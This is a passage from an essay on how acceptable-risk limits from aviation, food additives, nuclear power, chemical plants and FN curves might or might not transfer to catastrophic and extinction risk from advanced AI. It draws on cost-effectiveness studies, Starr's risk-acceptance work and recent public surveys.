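2. Problems with the aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of these, or one per 10 million hours.
3. New designs should do no worse than that.
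4. An aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely. Each may therefore occur at most once in a billion hours.

The guidance describes the 100 as an assumption made "arbitrarily". The assumption had a practical purpose, since without it nobody could tell whether a design met the target until engineers had analysed all the systems together. But the figure that looks strictest in safety regulation came from an aim to do no worse than the existing fleet. An airliner with all 100 conditions exactly at the limit, flying 3,000 hours a year, would have a 3 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident from its systems each year, which is 300 times the large release goal. The figure also excludes some well-known causes of aircraft loss. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the American guidance of 1988, leaves debris from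 a burst engine rotor or a broken propeller to separate rules.

The European regulator plans to apply the same 1 in a billion to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, even though the number was derived for airliners. If an air taxi had only 20 of these failure conditions, its total allowed risk would be a fifth of an airliner's. There may be good reasons to be stricter over a city, but the factor of five would come from a divisor that someone picked for airliners.

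For AI, nobody has settled what the unit should be. Take an invented world in which ten developers each release five models a year, and apply 1 in a million in three ways:

| The limit of 1 in a million covers | Worldwide chance of disaster per year | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| each model, over its lifetime | 50 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| each developer, per year | 10 in a million | 1 in 5,000 |
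| the whole world, per year | 1 in a million | 1 in 50,000 |

Borrowing aviation's unit, the hour of operation, would be far worse. If 10 million copies of AI models ran around the clock, a limit of one disaster per billion hours would allow about 88 disasters a year.

Regulators also have to decide which harms count toward the same limit. American rocket launches used to have three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator merged them into a single limit of 1 in 10,000, which kept the total about the same. An AI developer with separate limits of 1 in a million for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control has allowed itself a total of 3 in a million. Regulators must also choose the period a limit covers. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on harm within 12 months would suit companies' planning but miss a biological weapon that took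 several years to develop.

Defenders can reply that converting every limit into the same unit, such as the yearly risk to one person, makes the strictest a definite number again. Someone who lives near a single reactor faces releases from that reactor, but everyone alive faces the risk from every AI model that could kill everyone. For extinction, then, the natural counterpart of one reactor is all the world's AI together, and the bottom row of the table is the right one. A regulator would still have to divide the 1 in a million among developers, but the total would be settled.

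I think nothing so neat is available for smaller harms.

A model that helps someone black out a city endangers the people who live there. A limit per model, per developer or per city would protect them differently, and converting between units doesn't determine which limit to use.

### When the strictest limit is zero

Taken literally, the strictest limit in force is the Delaney Clause of the 1958 law on food additives, not the nuclear goal or the Swiss line. The clause bars the FDA from treating an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, even if the dose is tiny or the benefit is large. Holding AI to that standard would mean banning any system that could cause the harm at all.

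The clause became much stricter over time without anyone amending it. It seemed practical in 1958 because few additives were thought to cause cancer. A scientist at the National Cancer Institute had listed only four direct additives, eight food colours and three classes of contaminant as potential targets. By 1979 chemists could detect some substances in amounts up to 10 million times smaller than in 1930, and toxicologists were finding many more carcinogens, including natural ones in ordinary food.

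Merrill describes how the FDA tried to avoid applying the law. It decided that industrial pollutants in fish were not "additives", because they served no purpose in food. When it did propose to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977, consumers and doctors protested, and Congress quickly blocked the ban. In 1986 the FDA approved a dye for use in drugs and cosmetics, estimating the dye's cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion. A court overturned the approval the next year. The judges agreed that the risk could fairly be called trivial, but held that the law made no exception for trivial risks.

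Pesticides caused the most trouble, as Cross explains in *The Consequences of Consensus*. Regulators could weigh costs against benefits for residues on raw food, but the Delaney Clause applied if processing made a residue more concentrated. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences report showed how this could increase cancer. Suppose two pesticides work equally well on apples, and the less carcinogenic one becomes slightly concentrated in processed apple products. The clause could force the EPA to ban it, and farmers would switch to the more dangerous one. The academy called this the Delaney Paradox.

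The EPA responded in 1988 by exempting residues with a lifetime cancer risk below 1 in a million, but a court struck down the exemption in 1992. Potato growers stood to lose the two fungicides that controlled blight. In August 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause. The new law requires a "reasonable certainty" that residues in both raw and processed food are safe, which Turner (2011) reads as a cancer risk of no more than 1 in a million. This relaxed the strictest rule and, on Turner's reading, tightened the laxer one. The clause still applies to other food additives.

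Limits of zero would remain in the comparison even if a defender of levelling up excluded the Delaney Clause on the grounds that it contains no probability and so isn't a risk limit. Hong Kong and Belgium draw FN curves that permit no accident with more than 1,000 deaths. A better reply is that a limit of zero is effectively a ban, which a society that keeps running chemical plants can't intend. The right benchmark would then be the strictest limit under which some regulated activity continues.

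This amendment is sensible, but it weakens the argument for dismissing a lax limit just because cost helped to shape it. If a defender can reject a limit as unworkable, other regulators can say that they rejected strict limits for the same reason. Someone who thinks that no chance of extinction is acceptable can avoid this problem by embracing the ban, as Russell did in his answer to Handelsblatt.

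### Round numbers worth having

A more general reply to all these complaints is that a limit can be roughly the right size even if its exact value is arbitrary. Nobody can show that a speed limit should be 30 miles per hour rather than 31, but a limit of 3 would be useless and one of 300 would be deadly.

Toxicologists have long acknowledged that such limits are arbitrary. Lehman and Fitzhugh, who defended keeping exposures a hundredfold below the level that seemed safe in animals, called that margin "a good target but not an absolute yardstick" in 1954, according to *The origin of the 10⁻⁶ "one in a million" acceptable cancer risk*. FDA's *Animal drugs, feeds, and related products* likewise describes the permitted cancer risk as "on the order of" 1 in a million.

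A speed limit is also useful because everyone knows it in advance. Koessler and colleagues make a similar point about AI companies, which have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable once they have estimated it. A number fixed beforehand makes that harder, even if a slightly different number would have worked as well. *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals* (Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, 1992) reports that American legislators wanted numerical limits on cancer risk for a related reason, to reduce agencies' discretion. But Rosenthal and colleagues doubted that one acceptable level should apply everywhere. And when Congress put such a number in the Clean Air Act in 1990, it was only to decide which pollutants needed further attention.

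The reply is a better defense of numerical limits in general than of the strictest one. Getting the order of magnitude right requires reasons for choosing one order over another, and the FDA's reasons barely distinguished 1 in a million from 1 in 10,000. The large release goal is also 1 in a million, and the British limit for a transport accident with 1,000 deaths is also 1 in 10,000. The harms are very different, but anyone who wants to hold AI developers to 1 in a million rather than 1 in 10,000 will need better reasons than the FDA had.

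A convention's value in one field doesn't easily transfer to another either. Drivers, road builders and police have adapted to the 30 mile per hour limit, which is a reason to keep it on roads but not to impose it on boats. AI developers have not adapted to the large release goal, and it isn't a settled convention even in nuclear engineering, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later abandoned it.

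## The case for evening out protection by cost

A regulator who wants a reason to choose a limit of 1 in a million over 1 in 10,000 can look at the cost of safety. Many economists argue that uneven limits lead to avoidable deaths, because the money one regulator spends on removing a tiny risk could have removed a much larger risk elsewhere. On this view, some regimes should tighten their limits and others should relax theirs, until an extra dollar spent on safety saves as many lives in one regime as in any other. Neither the strict regimes nor the lax ones would then be a model for the rest.

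### Moving money between regimes

Suppose a country spends $70 million a year on safety, with a lax regime for dams and a strict one for reactors. The invented figures below show how many lives each successive $10 million saves.

| Spending | Lives saved at dams | Lives saved at reactors |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 20 | 15 |
| Second | 12 | 9 |
| Third | 8 | 5 |
| Fourth | 5 | 3 |
| Fifth | 3 | 2 |

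The country now spends $20 million on dams and $50 million on reactors, which saves 66 lives. If it moves $20 million from reactors to dams, it saves 5 fewer lives at reactors and 13 more at dams, for a total of 74. Moving another $10 million would lose 5 lives to save 3, so it should stop there. The last $10 million spent on dams then saves 5 lives, as does the last $10 million spent on reactors, at a cost of $2 million per life.

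The equal-marginal-cost rule divides a fixed budget so that the last dollar spent on each hazard saves the same number of lives. Let L₁(x₁) and L₂(x₂) be the lives saved by spending x₁ on one hazard and x₂ on another. If each extra dollar saves fewer lives than the one before, the budget saves the most lives when L₁′(x₁) = L₂′(x₂). The rule evens out the cost of saving one more life, but people below a dam may still face a different risk from people beside a reactor.

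Levelling up would do better in this example, if the country could pay for it. Raising spending on dams to $50 million would save 82 lives in total, but it would cost an extra $30 million. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the country has that money, and whether spending it elsewhere, such as on a hospital, would save more lives.

### What American safety money buys

The best-known attempt to measure the unevenness is *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). Tammy Tengs and her colleagues collected published economic analyses of 587 ways to prevent early deaths in the United States, adjusted the results where they could to make them comparable, and expressed each as a net cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per life-year. The median was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000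 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

The next year, Tengs and John Graham, the director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, estimated how many lives were lost because of this pattern. They took the 185 measures that had national data and asked experts how widely each was already in use. Tengs later reported, in a summary for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank, that the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 1.23 million years, a difference of about 60,000 lives a year.

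One of her examples compares two very small programmes. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million for each year of life saved, while screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost $236. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening would have covered the fifth of black newborns who were not being screened and added 192 years of life.

Graham called the loss "statistical murder" and cited the research when he urged Congress to reform regulation. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objected that most of the expensive rules had never existed. The EPA had put only 11 of the second study's 90 toxin controls into effect. No agency had even proposed the most expensive entry in the first study, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year. Tengs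 and Graham treated at least 59 of the rules that were not in effect as partly in use, so their calculations reallocated money that nobody was spending. They also listed some measures more than once, and the phosphorus plants appeared five times.

Heinzerling's other main objection was to discounting. Tengs and Graham reduced future benefits by 5% a year, which lowers the measured benefit of cancer rules because cancers often appear decades after exposure. At that rate, preventing a death 40 years from now counts about a seventh as much as preventing one today. A sevenfold reduction is too small to explain the gap of nearly 150 to 1 between the medians for toxin control and medicine.

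Another bias made cancer rules look like better value than they were. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, described how American agencies chose the cautious assumption at each step of a cancer estimate. If an estimate multiplies five factors and each is double its expected value, a rule based on it would appear to save 32 times as many lives as it really would.

Tengs defended both studies in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002). According to Heinzerling's *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), Tengs relied on experts who believed that some firms had adopted the controls voluntarily. Heinzerling doubted that firms would volunteer to spend millions of dollars per life saved, and she never learned which controls the experts meant.

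This dispute casts more doubt on the figure of 60,000 lives than on the unevenness itself. But the study isn't strong evidence about risk limits, because over half of the gain came from medicine. Moving money among the EPA's own rules would have saved at most about 1,200 lives a year, less than 2% of the gain. Heinzerling also noted that Tengs and Graham reallocated money only from programmes that save lives, never from bombers, farm subsidies or cable television. A supporter of levelling up could make the same point about the missing $30 million for dams.

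### How a strict limit can cost lives

Strict rules can also kill people directly, by keeping a safer product off the market. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argued that American law routinely did this because it treated new risks more harshly than old ones. To set standards for an old risk, such as burning coal, an agency had to show that the danger was significant. But for a new risk, such as a food additive or a nuclear plant, the developer had to prove safety before getting a licence, and the agency rarely had to consider the cost.

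Older risks were regulated leniently. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a limit on cotton dust even though the workplace safety agency expected 15% of textile workers to continue suffering from byssinosis, a lung disease. The law required only what was "feasible", and a stricter limit would have cost the industry too much.

Huber thought the reason was mainly political. Cleaning up an old industry angers its owners and customers, while people who would have benefited from an unlicensed product don't know what they have lost. He therefore agreed with one premise of the case for the strictest limit, that old risks that are expensive to fix get lax rules. But he drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that strict rules for new products often made life more dangerous, since new products usually replace more dangerous old ones.

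In one of his examples, the FDA banned soft-drink bottles made of a plastic called acrylonitrile because traces of it, a carcinogen, leached into the drink. By law, the agency couldn't consider that glass bottles sometimes exploded and had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year before plastic ones arrived.

Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a similar problem in how regulators handle uncertainty. One chemical carries a yearly cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. Another is probably harmless but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. A regulator who judges by the worst case will ban the second chemical, although its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first.

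Huber's argument applies to an AI system that would replace something dangerous, such as a tired human driver. It applies less well to extinction risk, because an AI model that might kill everyone doesn't replace an older product with the same risk. The exception would be an AI that protected humanity from other disasters, as Aaronson hopes AI will.

Evidence that caution can cause deaths comes from Japan. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the country stopped all its reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that people then used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting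 Nuclear Power Production* (2021), includes the finding about cold weather but not the comparison with the accident.

The comparison is less secure. In a brief for the Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, the same economists put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They concluded that higher prices had "likely" killed more people than that within four years, but only by extending their estimates to the whole country. It is also odd to count the evacuation deaths against the accident, since they too resulted from a precaution.

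Since closing reactors couldn't undo Fukushima, it is fairer to compare the closures with the future accidents they might have prevented. If four years of closure caused as many deaths as Fukushima, the closures saved lives overall only if a similar disaster would otherwise have happened more than once every four years. Japan had run commercial reactors for about 45 years before Fukushima. Even if the economists' estimate were ten times too high, the closures would have prevented only about as many deaths as they caused. Counting deaths from burning more fossil fuel would make the closures look worse, though a full accounting would also include the towns that people had to abandon.

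So the basic finding would hold even with a large error. But it is weaker evidence against strict limits, because Japan shut down its whole nuclear industry within about a year, and a limit that applied only to new reactors would have raised prices much less.

### Growth against extinction

The main drawback of a strict limit on AI is that AI's benefits arrive later or not at all. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, built a simple model of this trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Society chooses how many years, T, to run AI. While AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g and humanity faces a yearly chance δ of extinction. When AI stops, consumption stays at the level it has reached and the danger ends.

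Society wants the highest value of e^(−δT) × u(c), the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption at that point. It should therefore stop when

δ × v(c) = g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss from running AI a little longer, and the right side is the gain in consumption. As people get richer, v(c) rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

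How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ, in the formula u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where ū is a constant that reflects how much better it is to be alive than not. When γ = 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. The table assumes growth of 10% a year, an extinction risk of 1% a year, and a year of life initially worth six years of consumption.

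| γ | Years of running AI | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

The accepted risk falls so sharply because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), citing Jones, explains that even enormous consumption then adds only a finite amount of utility. With the same inputs, unlimited wealth overnight would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 1 in 7 if γ = 2, and at most 1 in 13 if γ = 3.

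*The Economics of p(doom)* also warns that this kind of formula uses the same number to represent people's willingness to shift consumption between years and to determine how much extinction risk humanity should accept. The decision to deploy AI may fall to a few people who are unusually comfortable with risk, so a γ of 1 or less may describe what actually happens.

Even the cautious rows of the table allow far more risk than the nuclear figures do. At the start, when a year of life is worth six years of consumption, running AI is worthwhile in the model if the yearly risk is below g/6, whatever the value of γ. With 10% growth, the limit is 1.7% a year. A limit of 1 in a million would make sense only if AI raised consumption by about 0.0006% a year.

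Anyone who wants AI held to a limit as strict as the nuclear one therefore has to reject part of the model. The best candidate is its assumption that society can't adopt AI later. If researchers could make AI much safer in ten years, a strict limit would delay most of the growth by ten years instead of forfeiting all of it.

Delaying AI can still do serious harm if AI saves lives. Jones finds that people should accept much more extinction risk when AI also lengthens lives, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does. About 60 million people die each year, so an AI system that could prevent a tenth of those deaths would save 6 million lives a year. Suppose delaying it for a year would cut its extinction risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. The delay would save an expected 790,000 of the 8 billion people alive, far fewer than the 6 million the system could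 have saved that year. But if the delay cut the risk from 1% to 1 in a million, it would save an expected 80 million.

### Where the rule breaks down

Evening out protection by cost doesn't have to mean going easy on AI. Someone can think that regulators have been much too strict with nuclear power and still want severe limits on AI, because the possible losses are so much larger. Take a safety measure that costs $10 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of extinction. Its value for money depends on how high that chance was to begin with:

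- 1 in 100: 40 million expected lives saved, at $250 each
- 1 in 50,000: 80,000 lives, at $125,000 each
- 1 in a million: 4,000 lives, at $2.5 million each
- 1 in a billion: 4 lives, at $2.5 billion each

American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so the measure is worth buying in every case but the last. It would still be worth buying for a developer that already met the large release goal. The equal-marginal-cost rule can therefore justify limits as strict as the nuclear ones when safety costs only money, but it may favour a much laxer limit when safety requires delay, because people die while they wait. An economist could consistently want AI companies to spend far more on safeguards and oppose a long pause.

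All of this requires an estimate of the risk, and the first and last lines of the list differ by a factor of 10 million. Nichols and Zeckhauser remark that in the debate over air bags, estimates of lives saved were considered far apart when they differed by a factor of two. They propose handling uncertainty by averaging the estimates, with each weighted by the probability that it is correct. For AI, the highest estimate would dominate that average, so the result would depend almost entirely on how likely the regulator thought that estimate was to be correct. A regulator who gave a 10% chance to the figure of 1 in 100 would get an average of at least 1 in 1,000, however small the other estimates were.

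The rule also works best where people can correct mistakes. A country that moves too much money from reactors to dams will see the results and can move some of it back, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction. The usual methods leave out most of what extinction would destroy, because they count the people alive today and discount the future. Heinzerling points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, the deaths of a billion people 500 years from now count for less than one death today.

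An economist can reply that irreversibility is just a very large loss, and that a better calculation would include future generations and use a lower discount rate. This reply is coherent, but it makes the result depend mainly on ethics and much less on costs that a regulator can measure. When Kent included future generations, his limit for extinction became 10 million times stricter.

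## The case that the differences are often justified

The equal-marginal-cost rule counts a death on a ski slope and a death beside a chemical plant as the same loss. Many people think a regulator should treat them differently, because the skier chose the danger and enjoyed it, while the plant's neighbour did neither. If they are right, a country can set very different limits for the two without being inconsistent.

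The difference between Dutch risk limits for hazardous sites and for floods is probably justified. The Netherlands forbids hazardous sites from exposing anyone to a yearly chance of death above 1 in a million, but its target for floods is only 1 in 100,000. Both dangers can kill many people who never chose them. But a company creates the danger from a chemical plant and profits from it, while flooding is a natural danger that mostly threatens the people who benefit from living behind the dykes. Someone who thinks those facts matter has no reason to bring the two limits closer together. On this view, AI should take its limit from the regulated activity it most resembles, whether that limit is strict or lax.

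### Starr's factor of a thousand

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the classic attempt to measure such differences in "Social benefit versus technological risk" (1969). He assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so that accident statistics would show what people accept. For each activity, he estimated deaths per hour of exposure and measured the benefit in dollars, using what people spent on the activity or what it added to their income.

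Starr found that people accepted about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit, such as living with electric power. He also found that the accepted risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Starr's two findings can cancel out. Ten times the benefit allows 1,000 times the risk, which exactly offsets the 1,000-fold reduction for involuntary risks. If AI were ten times as valuable as electricity, Starr's rule would let it impose as much risk on unwilling people as electricity could impose on volunteers. Starr called the relationship crude, and nobody should use it to set a limit, but it shows that the involuntary nature of a risk isn't enough on its own to justify a strict limit.

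### Asking people instead

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues tested Starr's idea by asking people directly. Their 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, rated the risks or benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They then said how much safer each would have to be, or how much riskier it could be, for its risk to be just acceptable. Finally, they rated each activity on nine features, including whether people chose the risk, whether they could control it and whether it killed many people at once.

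Participants judged about half of the risks too high and only 40% acceptable as they stood, whereas Starr's assumption implies that most should have been content with the risks they already faced. They agreed with Starr that more beneficial activities could be riskier, though the correlation between benefit and acceptable risk was modest, at 0.42 in one group and 0.31 in the other. They also held involuntary risks to a stricter standard, but control, familiarity and knowledge of the danger affected their answers too, so Starr may have attributed to choice an effect that partly came from these other features.

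Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016, *What makes risk acceptable?*) repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. People still ranked the 30 risks in much the same order, but the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. Choice and control were so closely correlated (0.80) that a comparison of 30 activities can hardly separate them.

Some of the 2013 answers contradict Starr. The participants who had rated risks wanted skiing to be about 12 times safer and nuclear power only 2.5 times safer, and they were content with the danger from handguns, which they had rated the riskiest item on the list. The implied acceptable risk for skiing was a tenth of that for nuclear power, although skiing was the most voluntary activity of all. Only 33 people gave these answers, and a few extreme ones could have moved the averages a lot, so they don't refute the double standard, but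 they suggest that nobody should treat the factor of 1,000 as a constant.

The ratings of nuclear power were much clearer. Participants considered it the least voluntary, least controllable, newest and most dreaded of the 30 items, and the most likely to be fatal when something went wrong. They rated only commercial aviation as more likely to kill many people at once, by a small margin.

That profile could explain why people want strict limits for reactors, but it may not justify them. Lack of consent and lack of control are plausible moral reasons for a stricter limit. Dread is a less plausible reason, unless the fear is itself a harm or reflects something that the death toll leaves out. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, asks whether officials overreact to rare but memorable dangers such as nuclear accidents and do too little about voluntary ones. Anyone who defends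 unequal limits has to say which features count and which don't, or the defence will justify any limit that a frightened public demands.

### What people accepted and what is acceptable

Starr's method also has a problem that better data couldn't fix. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, objected to basing standards on past practice because the past shows what people put up with, which may differ from what they would have chosen with better information or more power. A miner may take a dangerous job because the town has no other. A standard based on his choice would continue to allow a risk that he accepted because he was poor.

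They also argued that people accept options, not risks as such, so no level of risk is acceptable independently of the alternatives. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 1 in 100 chance of killing her has decided that the operation is better than the disease, not that a 1 in 100 risk is acceptable in itself. If a surgeon offered her a safer operation, she would refuse the first.

Both objections also count against levelling up, because it takes its standard from past practice too, by choosing the strictest existing limit. A society might have set a strict limit for reactors partly because it could burn coal instead.

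An early newspaper criticism of Starr, *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution*, shows how badly a borrowed standard can fit. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that rate as the criterion for a nuclear one. If a reactor accident spread radiation that caused 10 fatal cancers among a million people, a plant could have such an accident every two and a half years and still meet the criterion. The owner would want a better record than that merely to protect the investment, since the plant has to last about 30 years.

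The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson made a more general criticism in "Fallacies of Risk" (2004). He described a "sheer size fallacy", the argument that if people accept one risk, they should also accept any smaller one. A factory owner commits it if he tells his neighbours to accept his fumes because they are less dangerous than their cars. The neighbours can keep their cars and still object to the fumes, because they benefit from driving and may get nothing from the factory. They also don't have to choose between the two.

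Hansson pointed out that the reverse argument, that people who reject risk X should also reject a larger risk Y, fails as well. Supporters of a nuclear-grade limit for AI come close to making this argument when they say only that AI is more dangerous than a reactor. They also need to show that AI resembles a reactor in the other respects that matter, or that its benefits aren't large enough to make up for the difference.

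Elsewhere Hansson proposed a test that doesn't depend on the size of the risk. He argued that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic might pass, since most people impose a small risk on others by driving and benefit from others' driving. A factory that exposes its neighbours to fumes without benefiting them would fail, however small the risk.

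### Where AI fits

The table compares four activities on the features that defenders of unequal limits usually cite. The AI column covers only systems that might cause a global catastrophe.

| | Skiing | Flying on an airliner | Living near a reactor | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people at risk choose it? | Yes | Passengers mostly do | Rarely | No |
| Who benefits? | The skier | Mainly the passengers | Everyone who uses the electricity | Potentially almost everyone |
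| Who controls the danger? | Mostly the skier | Crew, airline and manufacturer | The operator | A few companies |
| How many could die in one event? | Usually one | Hundreds | Few at once, perhaps thousands later from cancer | Up to everyone |
| Could society recover? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it may lose land for decades | Possibly not |

Nuclear reactors are the closest match to AI. A person who has never used a chatbot would be as exposed to an engineered pandemic as the engineer who built the model, and neither could do much to protect themselves through skill or care. Koessler and colleagues expect much of the danger to come from a few decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. The people who make those decisions answer to shareholders and customers, who are a small part of the population at risk.

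These similarities can support a strict limit for AI even if every other regulator has set the right limit. The argument rests on a moral claim, that people may impose only very small risks of mass death on others without their consent, and a factual claim, that AI developers impose this kind of risk. It allows skiers and motorcyclists to take much greater risks because they choose those risks for themselves. This is probably the hardest argument for a strict limit to dismiss by pointing to lax rules elsewhere, because a defender can explain most of those rules without condemning them.

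Nuclear power is a poor match for AI in at least three ways, though, the most obvious being that extinction is irreversible. After a reactor accident, the rest of the country can send help, compensate the victims and change the rules, and regulators assume this when they set nuclear limits. Nobody would be left to do these things after an extinction. The nuclear limit would therefore be too lax for extinction, and no other regulated industry is a better match.

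AI's benefits, though, could justify a looser limit than a reactor's. A reactor produces electricity that a country could get from other sources, while advanced AI might cure diseases that nothing else can. If the gains reached everyone at risk, AI could pass Hansson's test more easily than a reactor does. But they may not. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, conducted in three rounds in late 2025. Even assuming pragmatic safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 above 10% for both "inequality & unemployment" and "power centralization". If they are right, many people could bear the risk of AI without getting much from it.

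AI is also too varied to be compared to any single activity. A man who asks a chatbot about his medication chooses a risk that falls mostly on him, and a limit suited to reactors would be absurd there. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers eight categories of harm, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination, and gives separate recommendations for each. Even a single limit for "catastrophe" would be too broad. The expert survey's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Because governments can compensate people for lost money, a limit based on the features of each harm would be far stricter for the deaths than for the financial loss.

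Even if AI matched the chemical industry on every feature, whoever modeled its limit on that industry would still have to choose which country's limit to follow. The British criterion for a major industrial accident allows one that kills 50 or more people up to once in 5,000 years, while the Dutch line for fixed sites allows it up to once in 2.5 million years. A refinery on the Thames and one near Rotterdam are alike in every row of the table, yet their limits differ by a factor of 500. Two democracies may reasonably choose differently, but then the difference comes from the choice and not from the risk. While the features can justify many differences between industries, they do little to explain differences between countries that regulate the same industry.

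### What people would accept from AI

If consent matters so much, regulators could ask people how much AI risk they would accept. The most relevant recent survey is Australian. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which it puts at one death per 30 million flights taken. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

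The survey answers consistently show that people want AI to be much safer than experts think it is, but they don't establish a single limit. Half the respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, which is 300,000 times the aviation figure, while the other half accepted it or were unsure. At least 44% of the sample must have both asked for aviation's level of safety and declined to rule out a 1% risk of catastrophe. The delay that most people supported would still leave a 1 in 200 chance of disaster.

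These people's answers may be consistent. The aviation question mentions no benefit, while the 1% question includes an enormous one, so the contrast may show only that they think benefits matter, as Starr's rule implies. Still, a campaigner who cites the 94% and an AI company that cites the other half of the sample could both claim public support.

Noetel's headline ratio has a different weakness, which is that it compares AI and aviation only by the size of their risks. By his count, aviation kills about 150 people a year, so a risk 4,000 times higher means about 600,000 deaths a year, which he pictures as five Dreamliners crashing every day. This treats a possible global catastrophe as a steady yearly toll and leaves out the features that make AI unlike aviation. Including them would probably have strengthened his case.

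It is harder to tell what risk American voters accept. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters who expect extinction but don't prioritise AI may doubt that politicians can prevent it, think it is far off, or have given the pollster an answer that they don't act on. These explanations are much more plausible than the idea that a quarter of voters accept a likely extinction, which Starr's method of inferring acceptance from behaviour might suggest. Fischhoff and colleagues' warning about past practice applies here too, because people can put up with a danger without agreeing to it.

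None of these questions asked people for the highest yearly chance of extinction they would allow. Until a survey asks this and tests whether the answers depend on the wording, public opinion is a better argument for more safety than for any particular limit.

### Extending two curves to eight billion deaths

FN curves seem to offer a way around the lack of a good match, because one could extend the limit line for industrial accidents to the deaths of the whole human population.

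The British criterion for 50 deaths comes from guidance that the Health and Safety Executive published in 2001. It is a single point, so extending it requires a slope. With the common slope of −1, the limit for N deaths is:

F = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N

At 8 billion deaths, the limit is about 1.3 in a trillion a year.

The Dutch line for fixed sites, F = 10⁻³/N², already has a slope of −2. For 8 billion deaths it gives a limit of about 1.6 in 10²³ a year. The two results differ by a factor of 80 billion.

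Most of that gap comes from the slope. The table applies each slope to each country's starting limit.

| Starting limit | Slope −1 | Slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| British: 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year | 1.3 in 10¹² | 7.8 in 10²¹ |
| Dutch: 10 deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year | 1.3 in 10¹⁴ | 1.6 in 10²³ |

Swapping the British starting limit for the Dutch one makes the result 100 to 500 times stricter. Changing the slope from −1 to −2 makes it 160 million times stricter from the British starting point and 800 million times stricter from the Dutch. The British limit starts at 50 deaths, and eight billion deaths is 160 million times as many. The steeper slope divides the permitted frequency by that factor twice instead of once. A regulator therefore has more reason to take care over the slope than over finding the strictest existing limit.

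Neither British nor Dutch officials had anything like this in mind. The British figure came from the risk people had tolerated around the oil and gas sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, so it has the same weakness as Starr's method. The Dutch rule helps planners decide, for example, whether to allow houses near a fuel depot. A chemical site can kill only the people within reach of it, and both rules assume that the surrounding society survives.

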